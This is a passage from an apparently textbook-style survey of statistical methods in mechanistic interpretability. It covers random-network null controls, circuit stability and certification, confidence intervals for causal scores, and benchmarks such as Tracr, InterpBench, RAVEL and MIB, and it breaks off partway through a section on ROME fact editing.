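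### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The standard analysis had tested many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 film reviews, and averaged each layer's activations over each review. They split these averages into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and checked which components correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance.

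Chance could easily explain the correlations. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty passes by chance when there is no real effect, so testing a hypothetical 50 components in each of 12 layers would give about 30 false positives. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss as luck, because the random BERT, like the untrained models that Sutter and colleagues tested, keeps a lot of information about its input. A review that contains "wonderful" produces different activations from one that contains "awful", so a probe can tell them apart even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

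### How much of a probing result survives

To separate what a model has learned from what any network would preserve, the researchers trained the same probe on many random networks and computed

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If 3 out of 100 do as well as the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks kept the network and randomised the labels, whereas this test keeps the labels and randomises the network.

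Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, and reaching it would take at least 239 random networks.

The researchers used 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks:

| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
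|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and the effects are much smaller |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers are significantly better |

The sentiment result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, although it never became significant.

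The places test repeats part of a study that looked for signs of a "world model" in language models. The random networks in this test kept the trained model's starting vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the outputs of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. The starting vectors are also learned during training, so Pythia has learned some geography, but much of it is available before any attention head or MLP layer runs.

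### Milder nulls

Randomising every weight is a crude control because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways unrelated to the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives, and what each can test depends on what it leaves intact in the trained network.

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The architecture | Would any network of this shape give the result? |
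| Random layers after trained starting vectors | What the model stores about single tokens | Do the layers add anything? |
| One reinitialised block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on these particular directions? |
| Early training checkpoint | The architecture and the first part of training | Does the result appear only once the model can do the task? |
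| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | Could the method fit labels that mean nothing? |

The random control has to suit the method. A random rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match and score just as well. It is a better control for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes each neuron's value with all the others. Most of these controls take little compute, since they need no retraining and some take a single run of the model or less.

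### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features when they applied SAEs to randomly initialised transformers. A likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. A random transformer still gives a word similar activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active on that word, and a person or a language model can give the feature a sensible label. Such a label therefore isn't evidence that training taught the model the concept.

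The features of trained models are not necessarily artifacts too. An SAE on a trained model may find the same word detectors along with concepts that no random network would separate, such as sarcasm. To check, researchers need to score the SAEs from the trained and random networks in the same way and attribute only the difference to training. They can also remove a feature from the trained model and test whether this disrupts one behaviour and spares others. A random network cannot provide such evidence because it has no sensible behaviour to disrupt.

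### A circuit as an estimate

A circuit found in a trained model can also depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Automatic searches rank connections by their average effect over a sample of prompts. That average only estimates the average over all prompts of the same kind, and a small error can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of corrupting a connection in GPT-2 small varies between prompts. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation was typically about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

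They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a range of years. For one comparison they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

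Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between runs | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

With an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Bootstrapping gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because it is meant to imitate drawing new data. One possible reason is that a bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with repeats filling the rest. The rows also average over different tasks, since the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement.

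Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections for the year task. The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet both had an error of about 20%. On the Mary and John task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of six and nine connections that shared one. Both of these circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that work.

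Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. But the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fall short of 0.8 and still have a stable core, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying.

### Mixed templates

Some of the variation comes from averaging over prompts that the model handles differently. In the preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. A circuit averaged over both groups is therefore a blend that depends on how many prompts of each type the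 dataset contains. The templates also had distinct circuits in the paper's other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections could do the same job, so the lack of overlap between circuits is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. As more direct evidence, Wu and colleagues report that they tried to use one prompt's circuit to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs. This is a single example, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

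They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which might have forced different templates to share a circuit. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but in one of the two coding tasks the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount. Overlap between templates may therefore have risen only because the model had fewer weights to use.

Variation between samples of prompts is easier to reduce. EAP-IG weights the rates at all its points between the two inputs equally, even though an activation may make most of its change in a single step. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each rate by how far the activation moves in that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with rates of 6, 6 and 1. EAP-IG gives the plain average, 4.33, while CEAP gives 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's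 circuits were generally at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

### Certified circuits

Resampling can also be part of the search itself. The method of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p, and search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep each component that appears in more than a chosen share τ of the circuits, and rule out each one that is absent that often.
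4. Make no decision about the remaining components, and leave them out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions in step 3 would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 for image models. These values give 0.598/0.511 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change.

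On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits were as accurate as the best EAP-IG circuits, with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On the year task, the guarantee covered 50 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. The researchers got this guarantee by setting p to 0.99, so each search saw only one prompt on average. The resulting circuit contains connections that the search selects when given almost any prompt in the dataset. These may be only a small part of what the model uses for the task.

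For an image-recognition network, the researchers repeated the procedure 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object. The average overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable objects. All 40 runs used the same images, so the figure measures only the effect of the random deletions. The overlap of 0.561 for the other circuits comes from changing the data, so the gap between the two figures does not show that certified circuits are far more stable.

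The accuracy results for images also need careful interpretation, because the researchers tested each object's circuit only on pictures of that object. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. On a collection of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Such a large improvement suggests that the circuits behave quite differently from the network they are supposed to explain.

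Stability is not evidence of correctness either. A search that always returned the first 100 connections in the model would have a perfect overlap of 1. Hadad and colleagues proved a different guarantee, which limits how far a fixed circuit's output can depart from the network's.

### Putting an interval on a causal score

Even for a fixed circuit, a score from a finite number of interventions is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a single-author preprint, writes such scores as

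θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a result between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and θ is the average of Y over all the inputs and interventions that the claim covers.

The choice of interventions can determine the result. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped unit values between inputs in both the original and simplified networks and compared their answers. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting either number without the swap rate would be misleading.

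The simplest interval for θ depends only on the number of trials, n, and the accepted chance of error, δ:

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Suppose a network answers as predicted after 900 of 1,000 swaps. With δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.857 to 0.943. This supports a claim that the IIA is above 0.85.

The calculation assumes that the researcher decided on 1,000 swaps in advance. Someone who checks the result after every swap and stops as soon as it looks good enough has many chances to get lucky. One way to allow for this is to divide the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, replacing δ with

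δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. At n = 1,000, δₙ is about 0.00000003 and the half-width becomes √(18.0/2,000) = 0.095. The interval now runs from 0.805 to 0.995, so the same 900 matches no longer support the claim, but the researcher can check the results and stop at any time.

Asiaee also uses a tighter interval based on betting. For each candidate value of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any candidate for which it does. For example, if the candidate is 0.5, the gambler could use a fixed bet that multiplies the money by 1.25 after a match and by 0.75 after a mismatch. Fourteen matches in a row would turn 1 unit into 22.7 and rule out 0.5.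 The money can grow faster when results vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments this reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

The choice of interval can determine whether the data support a difference between two methods. In the digit network, merging units preserved the original behaviour slightly better than keeping a random set of units, with a difference of 0.033. The simple interval had a half-width of 0.067, so the difference could have been due to chance. The betting interval had a half-width of 0.016, which is narrow enough to support the difference.

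For the Mary and John task, Asiaee compared circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring each circuit's activations in a corrupted run recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the logit difference on average. After 2,000 trials, the simple intervals had half-widths of about 7 percentage points, far too wide to rank the circuits. The betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.5 points, narrow enough to distinguish the 7-head circuit from the 13-head one. The circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads scored 97.0%, 97.1% and 97.2%, too close for these intervals to rank, although comparing the circuits prompt by prompt might establish their order.

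These intervals require scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100% and any below zero as zero. This hides cases in which a patch moves the output further than the clean run does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such cases are common for learned directions. A researcher who searches many components for the best one also needs wider intervals. For a search over all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a simple correction divides δ by 144. With the number of trials fixed in advance at 1,000, this raises the half-width from 0.043 to 0.066.

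### Errors that more data cannot fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A connection enters the circuit because of a few unusual prompts | More data, resampling, intervals, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | No circuit of ten heads reproduces the behaviour well | Reporting how badly the best candidate fits, or allowing other kinds of explanation |
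| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible circuits fit equally well | Tests on which the candidates disagree, or a justified restriction on the candidates |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | A researcher reports that a network computes sentiment because a probe can decode it | A suitable null model, or a narrower claim |

The intervals and resampling methods mostly address estimation error. Asiaee says that his method does not address whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. Stable scores don't rule out non-identifiability, and Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits don't prove it, because the instability could come from noise.

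More data can't identify a single circuit when either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, as in the network that motivated the completeness test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a version in which units A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Under zero ablation, A alone, B alone and both together are all perfectly faithful. Testing more inputs would only narrow the confidence interval around 100% faithfulness for all three. Choosing the smallest circuit excludes the pair but still leaves a tie between A and B.

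A different intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which intervention will separate the candidates. The paper recommends that they report every explanation that fits until they find such an intervention.

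## Known-answer models and shared benchmarks

Nobody knows in advance what mechanism a trained language model uses, so researchers who propose one can't check it against a known answer. One remedy is to build a network that uses a chosen mechanism and test whether an interpretability method finds it.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, while others select positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

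Tracr's running example is the program mentioned earlier that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", the compiled network works like this:

1. An MLP layer writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head gives equal weight to every position so far and averages those values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In this network, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input and the other 2 hold the results of the two steps. A researcher can therefore check exactly whether a method has found the right component and the right variable.

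Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The "x" program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

The compressed network for a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point the same way). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single numerical value. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

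### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, started from the other end and trained ordinary weights to follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each variable of the circuit to a component of the network, then trained the network to do three things:

- give the right answer on ordinary inputs;
- give the same answer as the circuit when the experimenter swaps a variable in the circuit and the matching component in the network;
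- keep its answer when the experimenter swaps a component that has no variable assigned to it.

They added the last requirement to an existing method. Without it, networks met the other two requirements but still used components outside the circuit for part of the computation.

Of the 86 small transformers in the collection, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main experiments until every swap in the validation data had the intended result. The models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

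Even here, whether the known circuit appears correct depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing components outside the circuit with their averages did not affect the output, but setting them to zero did. Training only requires that the output stay the same when these components take their values from another input. A component that adds the same constant on every input meets that requirement, even if later layers depend on the constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

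### Scoring a method against the answer key

Precision is the fraction of a method's selected connections that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the fraction of the circuit's connections that the method selects. Suppose a network has 100 connections, ten of which belong to the circuit, and a method selects twelve, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12 = 0.67 and its recall is 8/10 = 0.80. A method that selected all 100 connections would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10.

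Most methods rank the connections, and the researcher chooses the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time, did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison that relied mainly on circuits found by hand had not shown either method to be better. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly.

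Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on the best language models. But they also found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores. EAP relies on gradients, so its failure may reflect how the researchers made the networks.

Success on these networks is even harder to generalize to language models. Each network performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many. Researchers also built the known circuits to line up with whole heads and MLP layers, and a language model's mechanisms may not. A full explanation must also say what the parts of a circuit do, not only how they connect. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a preprint, builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents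 can explain what the parts do, because existing benchmarks mostly test whether a method can locate them.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Other benchmarks use ordinary language models and score the effects of interventions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find a feature that changes one attribute of a thing without changing its other attributes. For example, copying a "continent" feature from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying the same feature into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

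*RAVEL* has two basic scores. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the copy changes the answer as intended. Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of 1, so it would score about 50%. Two methods scored lower than that in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The best SAE features scored 48.6% on examples that were not in the training data, and copying the whole state scored 40.5%. DAS scored 56.5%, and a version trained for both Cause and Iso scored 60.1%.

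The second goal mattered because ordinary DAS is not trained to leave other attributes unchanged. When Huang and colleagues intervened on the continent feature that DAS had found, the city's time zone also changed 62% of the time. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Because the methods had different training objectives, the cause may lie in the model.

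Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, scored single directions on grammar, such as whether "The author near the senators" continues with "is" or "are". Their score is

log [ p(is) / p(are) before the patch × p(are) / p(is) after it ]

If the model prefers "is" by 8 to 1 and a patch makes it prefer "are" by 4 to 1, the score is log 32, or about 3.5. The score has no upper limit, so a direction that pushes the model further always scores higher. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS averaged 9.95 and probes averaged 3.42.

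Arora and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give", words unrelated to the grammar. Subtracting each method's score on this control left DAS with 2.48 and probes with 3.79. Control scores can be negative, so the difference can exceed the original score. Much of DAS's lead came from its ability to teach the model almost any pair of answers. The later re-analysis against whole-state patching led to a similar conclusion.

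### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These benchmarks each cover a narrow kind of method or task. Mueller and colleagues designed *MIB*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, to compare many methods on the same material. It has four tasks:

| Task | Examples | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | 40,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
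| Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits | About 75,000 | Llama |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer in the prompt | 260 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| School science questions, in an easy and a harder set | 7,500 | Gemma and Llama on the easy set, Llama on the harder one |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest is small by today's standards. GPT-2 small is used for only one task because it gets at most 10% right on the others. For the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues also trained a known-answer model of the indirect-object task, following InterpBench.

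Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. For a colour question, one of these might reorder the choices or change their letter labels. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload the results for scoring on a private test set. The private indirect-object prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

One track tests methods that find circuits. The other tests methods that find where a model stores a particular variable.

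### Two scores for a circuit

A method that ranks connections yields a whole series of circuits, one for each cutoff. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness, as the ratio defined earlier, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of them, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

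Here are two invented methods with only three points each:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The area over each interval is its width times the average height at its two ends. For method A,

CPR = 0.2 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.8 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.80

CMD = 0.2 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.20

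The same calculation gives method B a CPR of 1.20 and a CMD of 0.40. Method B does better on CPR but worse on CMD because its middle circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two scores add up to 1 and always produce the same ranking, so a disagreement means that at least one circuit has a faithfulness above 1.

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts of a model that help it do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including the effects of parts that push it towards the wrong answer. Leaving those parts out of a circuit can raise its CPR, so a high CPR is weak evidence that the circuit describes how the model works.

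### Which discovery methods led

The table gives CMD for some of the methods, except in the first column of numbers, which gives the AUROC on the known-answer model.

| Method | Known-answer model (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Llama, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
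| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The two versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they take their intermediate steps in the model's inputs or in its activations. Mueller and colleagues judged the input version best overall on CMD and CPR. Methods that rank whole components did poorly, partly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections.

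Exact patching did better than EAP on GPT-2 but much worse on Qwen, even though it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. On the known-answer model it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The second explanation fits the interactions between heads described earlier.

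In the two EAP rows, which version does better depends on the metric. *MIB* ablates with counterfactual values, and EAP does better on CMD when its search uses the same kind of value, as Mueller and colleagues expected. The AUROC involves no ablation after the search, and the version with average values does better on it. These results come from only one small model, but they suggest that some of the advantage of counterfactual values comes from matching the test.

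### Locating a variable

In the other track, a researcher submits a reversible map from activations to new coordinates and says which coordinates carry a variable. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The multiple-choice tasks have two candidate variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the base question has choices A to D with D correct, and the source question has choices W to Z with X correct. X is in second place, so swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", while swapping in its letter should make the model answer "X". A method that doesn't separate the two variables gets one of these swaps wrong.

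For addition, the variable is whether the units digits carry a one. They do in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so swapping the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the first sum's answer from 42 to 32. *MIB* also includes the part of *RAVEL* that covers a city's country, continent and language.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four simpler approaches. One copies the whole state, and the other three learn which items to swap, chosen from the SAE dictionary, from the activation's principal components, or from its single coordinates, which they call neurons. These are IIA percentages, averaged over layers, for all the approaches except principal components:

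| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions (Llama) | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer position, easy science (Gemma) | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Carried one (Llama) | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| A city's country (Llama) | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

DAS had the best average for nearly every variable, although selected neurons sometimes beat it at the single best layer. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because only DAS used the target variable to build its features. They treat its performance as an upper bound for methods that don't. No method clearly found the variable for the carried one in addition. Gemma's scores for it were at chance, so the model may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot find.

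The SAE result is more striking because SAE features did no better than the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special standing, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. But the test covered only publicly available SAEs and variables that people had chosen, so SAE features might still be useful for discovering concepts that no one had thought to test.

### The 2025 shared task and later use

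*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used *MIB*. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

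Arad and colleagues describe notable gains, which were larger on CPR than on CMD. The CMD baselines were already close to zero, and the new methods beat the best one by 0.01 at most. Some entries did much worse on particular models. On CPR, the best ensemble scored 2.43 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. All three scores are well above 1, which means these circuits overshoot the model.

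One baseline had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the same task in Gemma. A curve with an average height of 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1, which would make its CMD at least 2.20, so the two scores can't describe the same circuits. The organisers must have used the method's ranking to build a different set of circuits for each score. A method can therefore lead on both scores without producing any one circuit that does well on both.

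Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two non-linear extensions of DAS to the variable track. For Llama's knowledge of cities, the simpler one raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country, and from 63% to 72% for the language. It did not help with the carried one in addition. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem of Sutter and colleagues on unrestricted maps and warn that the extended methods may have learned the variables themselves instead of finding them in the model. The more flexible extension did about as well as the simpler one, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but the score cannot show whether the methods learned the variables.

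The organisers left the leaderboard open, and researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. The preprint *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement for the gradients in EAP-IG. It changes only that step, keeps the other settings, and takes the scores of existing methods from the original *MIB* paper.

*Slaying the Hydra* (preprint, October 2026) compares its own circuit method with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Summed over the twelve cases, 1 − CMD was 9.1 out of a possible 12 for the paper's own method and 1.0 for the rival. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, on the public data, but the results show that the choice between CPR and CMD can reverse a ranking.

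### What a shared score rewards

The variety of faithfulness tests that Miller and colleagues found is one reason to use shared benchmarks. When a benchmark fixes the inputs, replacement values and metric, a difference in score can at least be attributed to the methods. A private test set also makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The disappointing result for SAE features is more persuasive because Mueller and colleagues gave every method the same variables and swaps.

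Fixing these choices also fixes what counts as success, which gives researchers a reason to optimise for it. CPR and the *CausalGym* score both increase when an intervention pushes the model further than it would normally go. IIA does not, because it counts each match once, however strong the push. But IIA doesn't distinguish swaps that work through the model's own mechanism from those that work through a route the model doesn't use, such as the pathways Liu and Chen planted. A map flexible enough to compute the variable itself can also score well on IIA.

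CMD does not reward overshooting, but like other faithfulness scores, it averages over prompts and depends on the kind of ablation. On some tasks, the leading methods now score so close to zero that CMD can hardly distinguish them.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. *MIB* already reports whole-state patching in the variable track, and because entrants upload their trained maps, the organisers could check them for abnormal activity in later layers. Testing whether a map has learned the variable itself takes more work, because someone would have to train the same kind of map on a model with random weights.

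## Four lines of research in which later tests changed the claim

A claim about a particular mechanism usually changes when someone runs a test that the original researchers did not. This happened to claims about where models store facts, how small networks do group arithmetic, and whether SAE features are a model's basic units. Outsiders have more trouble testing claims about production models such as Claude because they do not have the weights.

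### Where a language model stores facts

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) claimed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve such facts while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt.

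Meng and colleagues' first evidence came from causal tracing, the form of denoising that adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores one activation from the clean run. The tracing effect is how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovers. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs alone at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs alone recovered only 1.6.

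They also restored the stream while holding later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers now had little effect, so the effect must normally pass through the later MLP layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not reduce the effect in a similar way.

The second line of evidence came from changing the weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key k, which stands for the subject, to a value v, which carries facts about it. To store a new value v* for a key k*, ROME changes the matrix W to

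Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C describes how keys vary over ordinary text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk* = v*. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix. Then if k* is (1, 0) and W maps it to (2, 1), storing the value (0, 3) instead replaces the first column of W with (0, 3). A subject whose key is (0, 1) keeps its old value. Real keys overlap, so C helps limit the damage to other facts.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing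 had found the largest effect. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

The comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing a particular fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could already complete, and edited each one at several layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually target, but ROME could still change those facts by editing within that range.

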